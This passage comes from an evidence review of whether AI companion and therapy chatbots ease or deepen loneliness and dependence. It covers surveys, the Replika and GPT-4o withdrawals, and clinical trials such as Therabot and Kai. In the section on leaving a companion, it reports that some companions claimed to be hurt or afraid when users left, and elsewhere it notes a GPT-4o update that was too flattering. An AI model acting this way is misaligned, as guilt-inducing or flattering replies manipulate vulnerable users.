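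### Does loneliness come first?

Almost none of these findings establish whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. Both could also be true, with lonely people using chatbots more and becoming lonelier as a result.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, ran four surveys over twelve months to find out whether loneliness comes before social chatbot use or after it. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey. Participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, whether for company, regular chats or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26%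 and 30% reported some social use.

A man surveyed in January, May and September might feel more isolated than usual in January, report using a chatbot more in May, and feel more isolated still in September. A single survey in May would show only that he is isolated and talks to a chatbot, while three surveys show the order of events. Loneliness predicts later chatbot use if many people's answers change as his did between January and May, and chatbot use predicts later loneliness if many change as his did between May and September.

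Folk and Dunn found both patterns when they measured loneliness with the single question about emotional isolation, but only the first when they used a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No clear effect |

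We can therefore be fairly confident that lonelier people tend to turn to chatbots later. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier is weaker. The broader measure is more stable, so it may miss small changes that the single question picks up, but answers to a single question vary more by chance. The analyses were exploratory, and the researchers urge caution.

Repeated surveys can also account for some hidden causes. A man who has been shy since childhood is shy in every survey, so researchers can remove the effect of his shyness by comparing his answers in each survey with his own usual answers. They can't do this for something that changes during the study. Suppose the man loses his job in March. By May he has free evenings and talks to a chatbot more, and by September he has lost touch with his old colleagues. Losing his job caused both changes, even though his chatbot use rose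 before his isolation did.

To reduce this problem, Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, break-ups and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected four months after a break-up, but they didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the link. But no list can cover everything, and this kind could easily leave out a slow falling-out with a sister.

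The four-month gap between surveys is another limit. If a conversation at three in the morning comforts someone for an hour but leaves them lonelier the next evening, the surveys can detect only the overall result. Also, only 979 people (46%) answered all four surveys. If those who withdrew from their friends also stopped answering, the study would understate any harm.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness. Most participants reported no social use, so the study is not mainly about heavy users. Its finding suggests that harm does not come only from long sessions with a companion.

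A shorter study of Chinese students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found mixed results. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second of three surveys were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates changes within a person from lasting differences between people, but it failed to reach a solution.

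### Older and isolated people

Dunn's suggestion that companions might do more for isolated older adults has some support. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances, these users scored 1.18 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.61 points for people at the lower quartile of social connection and 0.67 for those at the upper quartile.

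This large difference runs in the opposite direction to the Character.AI result, perhaps partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared companionship users with people who didn't use AI for company, some of whom may have had nobody to talk to. Zhang and colleagues compared companionship users with people who used the same chatbots for other reasons, such as entertainment. Using a companion could be better than having nobody to talk to and still be associated with lower well-being than using a chatbot for entertainment.

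The Guangzhou survey also can't show which way cause runs, and this could make chatbot use look more beneficial than it is. Older people who are curious and in good spirits may be more likely to try talking to an AI, and the statistical adjustments may not capture that. Each person answered only once, and the researchers didn't draw a random sample. Still, a survey of Japanese adults points the same way. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, cite it as finding that companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

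Among the 168 companionship users in Guangzhou, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each additional point on the scale of emotional dependence on the AI. This held after the researchers accounted for how often people used it. So if an isolated widower chats with an AI every day, distress whenever it is unavailable would be a better reason to ask how he is than the daily use itself, which may be no cause for concern.

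### How many people are affected

Constant availability doesn't lead most people to constant use, even among enthusiasts. Liu and colleagues recruited 666 adults through online communities for AI companion users in China. Only 12.8% used a companion every day, and 40% used one at most two days a week.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", or about 1.2 million of the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer reported the figure, which accompanied *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI's announcement of changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

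The 0.15% figure is small partly because it is a share of all users, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet. If 3% of users had an emotional conversation in a given week, which is close to Anthropic's figure for the share of Claude conversations, the 0.15% would be one in twenty of those users. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be much higher or lower, because Anthropic's figure counts conversations rather than people and the two companies' users differ.

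OpenAI's figure could also be too high or too low. Signs of attachment are so rare that wrongly flagging one user in a thousand would account for two-thirds of the total. But the figure could also miss people, since someone who can't sleep without ChatGPT may never write anything that reveals it. It covers only a single week, so the number of people who show signs of attachment over a year is probably higher.

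The best guess from this evidence is that perhaps a few in every hundred people who use chatbots for emotional support become dependent on them, and that the share is higher on apps built for companionship. That would still be a very large number of people. A limited search found no recent company figures on how long companion sessions last or how many take place at night. Companies could probably use their own logs to work out how many people talk to a companion after midnight on most nights, and whether that number grows the longer people have had the app.

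## Does memory deepen the bond, and what happens when the companion is lost?

Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may not want to repeat everything to another one. Memory might therefore keep people with a companion in a way that constant availability and patience don't. The evidence comes from one trial that gave some people a chatbot with memory and others one without, and from people's reactions when companies changed or closed their companions.

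### How a chatbot remembers

A chatbot's memory is separate software that inserts text from earlier conversations into the next one, usually where the user can't see it. It's needed because a language model doesn't normally retain information about users from one conversation to the next. The software may save short notes ("has fallen out with her sister"), summarise whole conversations, or search old ones for passages that resemble the latest message.

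Kirk and colleagues used a summary of each day's conversation, one of each week's, and a running summary of everything so far. The summaries also recorded what the chatbot had said about itself, presumably so that it wouldn't contradict itself later.

A friend's memory fades and changes, while a chatbot's stored note stays the same until somebody changes or deletes it. Suppose the woman who has quarrelled with her sister calls her sister a parasite at three in the morning. A friend would probably remember the quarrel but forget the word, especially once the sisters had made up. If the friend did bring it up, the woman could say she never meant it, and they could argue about that. If the chatbot's software saved the remark, it could resurface six months later in a conversation about Christmas, and the woman can't dispute a note she doesn't know exists. But if the saved summary leaves something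 out, the chatbot has no trace of it, whereas a friend might recall it with a little prompting.

Verì (2026) points out in *Relic and Gumi*, a design for a companion's memory, that a wrong memory can make people feel misunderstood, and that a correct one can feel invasive at the wrong moment. Searching old conversations for relevant passages doesn't solve this. The software would retrieve the remark about the parasite in any conversation about the sister, because the remark is highly relevant there.

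### Why a shared past might hold people

The most obvious attraction of memory is convenience, since a user doesn't have to explain again who her sister is or what they fell out over. Memory can also make a chatbot seem like somebody she has a history with. In their study of teenagers' Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI can feel mutual when the AI's replies fit what the user has just said, when the two seem to share a past, and when there seems to be somebody there. A forgotten detail can then hurt as it would if a friend forgot it.

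Memory also makes a companion harder to leave. A user who switches after a year of confiding in one companion has to start over with the next, unless she can take her history with her. Economists call this a switching cost. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites researchers who argue that people who can't move their data become locked in to a service and lose bargaining power when the service changes. A user can be locked in without being fond of the companion, much as people stay with a bank they dislike because moving their payments is a chore.

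### The trial that varied memory

In a month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave 999 people a chatbot with memory and 997 people one without. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, and the others averaged 33.0.

Memory otherwise made surprisingly little difference. People whose AI had memory found it no more likeable, engaging or helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better or worse. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, memory did move people's view of the AI about 3 points towards friend, while a warm manner moved it about 14 points compared with a cold one. Memory also made the AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious, but most of its effects on attachment were too small to detect.

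Kirk and colleagues suggest that a friendly chatbot gives an illusion of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher on remembering them than those with a cold version did. A question like "How are you feeling about things today?" sounds like it comes from someone who remembers yesterday, though it would suit anyone. If warmth already makes people feel remembered, real memory adds less.

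The trial's design may be another reason. Participants talked to the chatbot for at most three and a half hours and chose from 25 topics, so probably few of them had to explain the same personal problem twice. Half of them were also debating UK policy, where it hardly matters whether the chatbot knows about their personal lives.

The trial also could not test how hard it is to leave a companion, because nobody had a year of history to lose or another companion to move to. Within a month, memory seems to have made people hardly any fonder of the chatbot. Whether it makes a companion harder to give up after several years is still unknown.

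### Replika's change of personality

Cases where people lost a companion offer a rough test of how much they had come to depend on it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app gave minors access to sexual content. The company removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with people for months now answered, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company offered to restore the old version for anyone who had signed up before February.

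De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software sorted the posts by mood, and negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it.

Much of that rise happened because people posted more overall, and positive posts also increased, from 24 a day to 60. But the share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, compared with almost no change over the same weeks of 2022. This clear effect lasted for most of a month. It is harder to tell how much of it was grief. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but not reliably more common than anger, fear or surprise. Only subscribers had been able to use the feature, so some posters were presumably annoyed at losing something they had paid for. Others were in serious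 trouble, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to rate, out of 100, how much they would mourn various things if they ceased to exist. They gave their Replika 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Yet they expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favourite app or car. The mourning ratings therefore seem to measure something beyond irritation at losing a useful product. But the participants were probably among Replika's most devoted users, since its chief executive helped to recruit them through the company's official forums and about half regarded their Replika as a partner.

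### The end of GPT-4o

The largest such episode involved a general assistant, ChatGPT. OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, the company restored it within days for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

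For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 English posts on X about the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who had named their companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

Wu followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Some 22,879 of them gave a reason for keeping the model:

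| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Nothing else was as good | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

A post could be counted under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Shared history comes last, although 63% of the posts that mentioned it also mentioned trust or the relationship. It may rank low because ChatGPT's users mostly hadn't lost their history. Their accounts still held their old chats, and GPT-5 could use the notes ChatGPT had saved about them. GPT-5 also answered at any hour. But they had lost GPT-4o's way of talking, and one user compared the change to "meeting a new person".

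Replika's users had a similar experience, since the app still replied at once but in a different manner. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on what people think makes someone the same person over time. Changes in moral character or personality mattered more to participants than changes in memory, including when they thought about relatives with dementia. This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth affected attachment far more than memory did. People who lose a companion seem to want the same character back, and the record of past conversations may matter mainly because it helps recreate that character.

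*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, takes a less sympathetic view of the protest, saying that research on companions supports reading it as grief over an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too sweeping. A writer who had spent a year learning how to get good drafts from GPT-4o did lose something when OpenAI withdrew it, whatever they felt about it. Lai also found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Some protesters were mourning, while others objected to how the company had treated them.

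### When the app closes

In 2023, the companion app Soulmate shut down. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, surveyed 58 of its users, and Lai describes what she found. Some spoke of the end as a deletion or a departure, and others as a death. Users who thought of the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate mourned it as gone for good.

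How people explain a loss appears to affect how badly they take it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed posts in five companion forums and found that people's reactions depended on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the change was reversible. Users have some reason to wait and campaign if they believe the companion still exists but has been silenced by the company, but not if they believe it is dead.

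*Disrupted Companionship* (2026), the broadest comparison, tracked Reddit communities through 19 changes and closures. Software scored each day's posts and comments for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts, loneliness and grief. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions, and grief language became more intense. Several of these reactions were worse when the change broke the continuity of the relationship or when the company gave users little help with the transition. But this method can't fully distinguish members feeling worse from distressed people coming to the forum to post, since either can raise the daily average.

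### How typical are the people who grieve in public?

The 1,482 posts that Lai read came from only 381 accounts. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged nearly ten posts each. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it would be about 800,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would have posted in the protest. The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it.

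Public posts may exaggerate the typical reaction, since people who aren't very upset have little to post about. They may also miss people who are ashamed to say they are mourning a chatbot. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of 14 studies, call this "disenfranchised grief", meaning grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate. The studies did not diagnose anyone, and most of the evidence on distress came from interviews or online posts.

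Surveys and trials reach people who don't post online. One survey in the review covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. About 35% reported missing a chatbot after several days, as did about 50% of those who used social chatbots. This is a fairly mild reaction, but evidently a common one.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues was closer to an actual loss, because researchers told a broad sample of British adults that they would shut down the AI's servers. People who chose to say goodbye were much sadder about the conversations ending than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). People were also about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to these two groups. A month with a chatbot seems to be enough for many ordinary people to feel some regret when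 it goes. The panic and sleeplessness that some forum users describe are probably much rarer.

Grief also isn't proof of dependence. People can grieve for a dog even if they coped well without it on a weekend away. To show dependence, researchers would need to know whether people still struggled to sleep, work or manage their feelings some weeks after the loss, and none of these studies followed the same users with validated questionnaires before and afterwards. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found reports of unresolved grief and relapse into compulsive use, but also of people who gradually recovered their self-control and began spending more time with others. For that last group, the companion may have been displacing human contact, and losing the companion may have done them some good.

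### Always there, until the company changes it

Replika advertised itself as "Always here to listen and talk". It was available on any given night, but users could not count on having the same companion for a whole year, because the company could replace its personality with an update. A friend does not carry that risk, though she is less likely to answer at three in the morning.

The company that runs a chatbot can withdraw it, or change it in the middle of a conversation. From September 2025, ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional exchanges to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. A person who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth might therefore lose it when they were most upset. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according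 to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Companies often have good reasons for these changes. Replika acted under pressure from a regulator trying to protect children. OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. But a company that makes a companion less likely to foster dependence also takes something away from the people who already depend on it. Leaving the companion unchanged would expose new users to the same risk, so companies have to work out how to make the change gently.

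Two weeks' notice gave GPT-4o users time to save their conversations and say goodbye, but it didn't prevent protest, and posts about the model peaked around its final retirement. Some users may also need help leaving a companion by choice. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about deleting a companion or leaving it idle, and reports that some companions made this worse by claiming to be hurt or afraid. It suggests giving the companion a happy story about what happens to it after the user leaves. That might ease the guilt, but it also encourages users to believe that the companion is somebody they could wrong.

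### Letting users control the memory

Lai calls a companion that can't exist outside one company's product "platform-bound", and recommends archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new model. Namvarpour and colleagues want users to be able to control what a companion remembers and take their data elsewhere.

Exporting the record would make leaving easier, but it can't preserve the character. A user could give a new model every conversation she had with GPT-4o and still get replies in a different voice. Continued access to the old model would solve this, but the version that remains available may not be the one people used. After GPT-4o left ChatGPT, software developers could still use its November 2024 version, but according to Wu, OpenAI hadn't released a fixed copy of the later version that people had been talking to in ChatGPT.

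Verì has designed a memory that works more like an agreement between user and companion. The companion, Gumi, stores a memory only if the user has asked for it or confirmed it, and in the user's own words. Each memory has an expiry date and rules about whether and how often Gumi may bring it up. The user can correct or delete it. Under these rules, Gumi would not store the remark about the sister unless the woman wanted it to, and the memory could expire after the quarrel ended.

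So far only two people have tried Gumi, for about a month, and one of them was Verì. Neither reported signs of dependence, but this is very weak evidence with so few people. Parts of the design are also unfinished, and Verì hasn't verified that deleting a memory removes it from every part of the system.

Nobody has tested whether giving users this control makes them less dependent. Kirk and colleagues found that removing memory entirely made little difference to attachment, which suggests that this control may not reduce dependence, at least in the first month. Privacy and the freedom to leave are better reasons to offer it. Export could even prolong dependence if it lets someone rebuild the same companion each time a company closes one. Expiry could make a companion forget something the user still cares about, such as the anniversary of her mother's death.

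## Does round-the-clock access help people in treatment?

Someone who sees a therapist for an hour a week spends the other 167 hours without one, and most panic attacks and sleepless nights fall in those hours. A therapy chatbot can reply during all of them. If constant availability helps anyone, it should help people who are unwell and can't get help when they need it. Trials suggest that these chatbots help some people over a few weeks or months. It is much harder to tell whether constant access caused the improvement, or how people would manage if they lost it.

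### Therabot and the waiting list

In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published their trial of Therabot. It was the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), part of their reasoning was that companion chatbots can be very engaging, but their makers don't train or evaluate them to treat clinical symptoms.

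The Therabot trial had 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. People in the Therabot group could write to it at any hour for eight weeks, and it sent them prompts for the first four. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026), an article that compares several trials, reports that average depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list in the first four weeks. By week eight, they had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 on the waiting list.

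Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people using the chatbot, Therabot. That figure includes any improvement that would have happened without it, and people on the waiting list improved more than half as much. Only the 3.7-point difference between the two groups can be credited to Therabot, but that is still worthwhile for people who mostly weren't getting any other treatment.

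Even the 3.7 points may overstate Therabot's benefit, because the comparison group was on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, and some may put off tackling a problem until their turn comes. When Toshi Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of therapy for depression in 2014, people on waiting lists did worse than people given no treatment. Therabot's users also got prompts, attention and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), as well as the hope that comes with starting something new. To measure what night-time access added, the researchers would have had to give some people a version of Therabot that was unavailable at night.

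Dartmouth reports that activity rose at times such as the middle of the night, but average use over the whole trial was about six hours, or between six and seven minutes a day. With unlimited access, the typical user apparently chose when to write and did so in modest amounts, though a few people may have written for hours.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Neither Dartmouth's account nor Gallagher's mentions any measure of dependence. Participants could still use Therabot when they filled in the last questionnaire, so their scores don't show how they would have coped without it.

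### Kai and group therapy

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to twelve weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai is an AI agent that works inside an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations and sometimes checks in unprompted. On a scale from 0 to 21, the anxiety scores of students using Kai improved by about 2.2 points more than those of students in either of the other groups. Students using Kai also did better on depression than those on the waiting list, but not clearly better than those in group therapy.

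The same team published average scores for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, give these figures for anxiety:

| | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

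Anxiety among Kai's users improved by less than a point, and more than half of their advantage came from the other groups getting worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, during what Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* calls "prolonged security tensions" in Israel, and stopping anxiety from rising at such a time is a real benefit. But group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so Kai's better result doesn't tell us how it would compare with a good individual therapist.

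Anat Shoshani, who led the trial and is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, thinks constant access was a large part of the reason. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, she says that panic attacks happen at midnight and students spiral before exams, when a weekly group is no use. She also credits the AI's memory, because people didn't have to start over each time.

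This is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effects of availability or memory from those of the other differences between the groups. Kai's users had private conversations, for instance, while the others had to talk in front of a group. Kai also had a human support team on call at all hours, and the software alerted them if a student seemed to be in danger, so a companion app that was always available but had no such staff would be a different service.

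Students used Kai on about three days a week. Very lonely students used it roughly twice as much as those who weren't, and lonely or insecurely attached students improved more. One would expect these students to be most at risk of dependence, so their greater improvement complicates that worry. The researchers attribute their larger fall in anxiety entirely to heavier use. However, students chose how much to use Kai, and neither paper's abstract lists dependence among the outcomes. A lonely student who wrote to Kai every night and felt calmer may have been getting better, becoming dependent on it, or both.

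Kai's investigators said it was probably best as an adjunct or an early intervention, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. They don't propose it as a replacement for therapists.

### When more use goes with more improvement

Heavier use was also associated with improvement in a study of Ash, a therapeutic agent from Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, 2025) followed 305 American adults who had answered online adverts and scored at least 10 on a questionnaire for depression or anxiety. Participants used Ash for nine hours on average, spread over 18 different days. Their symptoms fell by nearly a standard deviation. They also became less lonely, felt better supported and had more contact with other people, and these gains were still present at ten weeks.

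If Ash caused those social gains, that would be good evidence against displacement. But the study had no control group, and people tend to answer an advert for a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt better a few weeks later without Ash. The study also left out anyone who didn't complete a second questionnaire, which probably removed a lot of people who had tried Ash and disliked it. Even among those who remained, 48% were "non-responders". Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI.

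Among the people who were improving, those who spent more minutes with Ash had larger falls in depression. This alone doesn't justify letting people use such a chatbot as much as they like, because feeling better may lead people to use it more. Suppose a chatbot has no effect. Of its 100 users, 50 happen to feel better within a fortnight, credit the chatbot and go on to use it for ten hours. The other 50 feel no better and stop after two hours. All the improvement would then be among the heavy users. Hull and colleagues compared use and improvement within the same two-week periods, so something like this could account for part of their result.

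A year-long trial of a chatbot called Rosie found the opposite pattern. Gallagher describes how researchers assigned 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minority groups in the United States to use either Rosie or a monthly children's book club. Those who used Rosie more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher, but they also slept half an hour longer. Rosie probably didn't make them anxious, since worried parents have more questions to ask and the researchers paid 50 cents per question. The same doubt about cause applies to the correlation for Ash.

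The comparison between the groups is more reliable, and it showed no benefit. After twelve months, the groups differed by 0.10 points in anxiety and 0.23 in depression. These results are consistent with an average benefit of at most about one point. But the typical participant started with an anxiety score of 2 out of 21 and a depression score of 3 out of 27, so there was very little to improve.

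Rosie was also never meant to be a therapist. Norell, Channell Doig and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers*, describe a tool for answering health questions. One mother in their focus groups remembered going to an all-night Walmart for formula at about 3 a.m. because her baby wouldn't feed. Having somebody to ask at that hour would plainly have helped her, but that help might not show up on a depression questionnaire a year later. Results for Woebot, a chatbot that delivers CBT, are more hopeful. Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026), in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, tested it after childbirth and reported possible benefits for stress and mood, though they call these findings exploratory.

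Even if more use helps, unlimited use isn't necessarily best, because going from ten minutes a week to an hour may do far more good than going from ten hours to twenty. In human therapy, too, the link between amount and benefit is hard to interpret. Michael Barkham and colleagues found that clients in British services who had more sessions were, if anything, less likely to have recovered by the end. This was presumably because people who got better quickly stopped going and those with harder problems stayed, not because the extra sessions did harm.

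### What the pooled trials show

The newest meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, combines 20 trials of generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports an average benefit for depression of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of depression to about the 42nd. A stricter calculation left open the possibility of no effect, and there was no clear effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed participants for more than three months.

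Other reviews give larger figures. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* covered 27 trials and found an average benefit of 0.55 for depression, but rated the evidence as low in certainty. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found 0.46, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found 0.40 for depression and almost no benefit for anxiety. These reviews cover different mixtures of chatbots, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. A modest effect on depression seems likely, but the effect on anxiety is doubtful, which is odd if a chatbot's main advantage is being available during a panic attack.

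A chatbot's measured benefit seems to depend a good deal on what it is compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, found that chatbots outperformed inactive or undemanding alternatives by about 0.4 standard deviations. They had no reliable advantage over alternatives that also involved conversation, although only two such comparisons were available. If another form of conversation works as well, constant access can't explain much of a chatbot's success, unless the alternative was just as available.

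Only one of these trials put people on a timetable. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta (2026) asked 104 adults to have three conversations a week for three weeks with either a therapy app or ChatGPT, while 43 others had no treatment. On the main depression measure, the therapy app group improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than the untreated group, and the ChatGPT group by 0.44 more. A second depression questionnaire showed no clear benefit from either. On the main measure, then, a schedule of nine conversations did about as well as unlimited access did in many other trials. The trial doesn't properly test the effect of limiting access, because people could still open the app at other times and many skipped sessions, with only 39% of the therapy app's users completing all nine.

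The benefits may also fade. A 2023 meta-analysis of older chatbots, *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, found a short-term effect size of 0.29 for both depression and anxiety. At longer follow-up, the effect shrank to 0.16 for depression and was no longer detectable for anxiety. Today's chatbots are far more capable, but we don't yet know whether they teach people anything that lasts longer.

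### A bond that is meant to end

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between therapist and client, together with their agreement on goals and how to reach them. Clients who report a stronger alliance tend to do better. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, and users of Ash rated theirs 3.96 out of 5 after six weeks.

Users seem to form a bond with a chatbot quickly. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people who had installed the chatbot Wysa within the previous five days, and they rated the bond at 3.98 out of 5. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa's maker. Such a high score in under a week suggests that the questionnaire partly measures a good first impression. With Ash, a higher alliance score in week two predicted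 less depression in week six, but people who had already begun to feel better by week two may have rated Ash more highly for that reason.

A person can have a strong therapeutic alliance without being dependent. For example, a woman who is afraid of buses might agree with her therapist that she will ride one alone by June and that they will then stop meeting. She could give the alliance the highest rating and still leave on time. Alliance scores don't measure whether a chatbot user has any such plan.

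Hull and colleagues also found that Ash came to mind moderately often when users were distressed. In human therapy that is usually a good sign, because a client who can remember what her therapist would say may not need to call. But Ash is on the user's phone, so a user who thinks of it might remember its advice and manage alone, or she might just open the app.

### The weekly hour

Weekly therapy sessions probably became standard more because of cost and scheduling than because of any theory of how people change. Therapists did not choose the weekly hour by testing it against the alternatives, and Freud saw patients as often as six days a week.

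There is decent evidence that weekly therapy is too little for some patients. Sanne Bruijniks and colleagues randomly assigned 200 depressed adults in the Netherlands to therapy once or twice a week, with the same maximum number of sessions. After six months, the patients seen twice a week were less depressed, and half as many had dropped out (16 against 32). The week-long wait between sessions seems to reflect a shortage of therapists' time, and shortening it helped. That supports the defenders of constant availability up to a point. But two sessions a week is very different from a reply at any hour, and in both groups the therapist still decided what a session was for and when to end it.

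Therapists plan the end of treatment for the client's benefit. The American psychiatrist James Mann offered exactly twelve sessions and named the date of the last one at the start, because he wanted clients to face the separation while he was still there to help them. Cognitive therapists want clients to become their own therapists, so they give them exercises to do between sessions, often see them less frequently towards the end, and help them write down what to do if their depression comes back.

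Some of what people learn in therapy seems to last. In a 2005 trial, Steven Hollon and colleagues spent the year after treatment following people who had recovered from depression. About 31% of those who had finished cognitive therapy relapsed, compared with 76% of those who had come off antidepressants. The therapy patients could have at most three more sessions that year, so they were mostly relying on what they had already learned.

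A shorter course can also be enough for people with severe problems. Shelley McMain and colleagues assigned 240 Canadians with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions and unstable relationships, to six or twelve months of the same therapy. The six-month course was no worse at reducing self-harm. Both trials show that many people can manage without a therapist afterwards, but neither tested whether ending therapy is itself helpful, because neither compared a planned ending with help that never ends.

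Researchers could fairly easily run Hollon's test on a chatbot by taking it away from people who had recovered and seeing who relapsed. The Ash study was not such a test, since 43% of its users were still talking to Ash between weeks seven and ten.

### Ringing a therapist at night

The therapy in McMain's trial was dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people at high risk of suicide. Clients have a weekly session with a therapist and a weekly class in skills such as tolerating distress. They can also phone the therapist between sessions, which makes DBT the closest equivalent in human therapy to a chatbot available at any hour.

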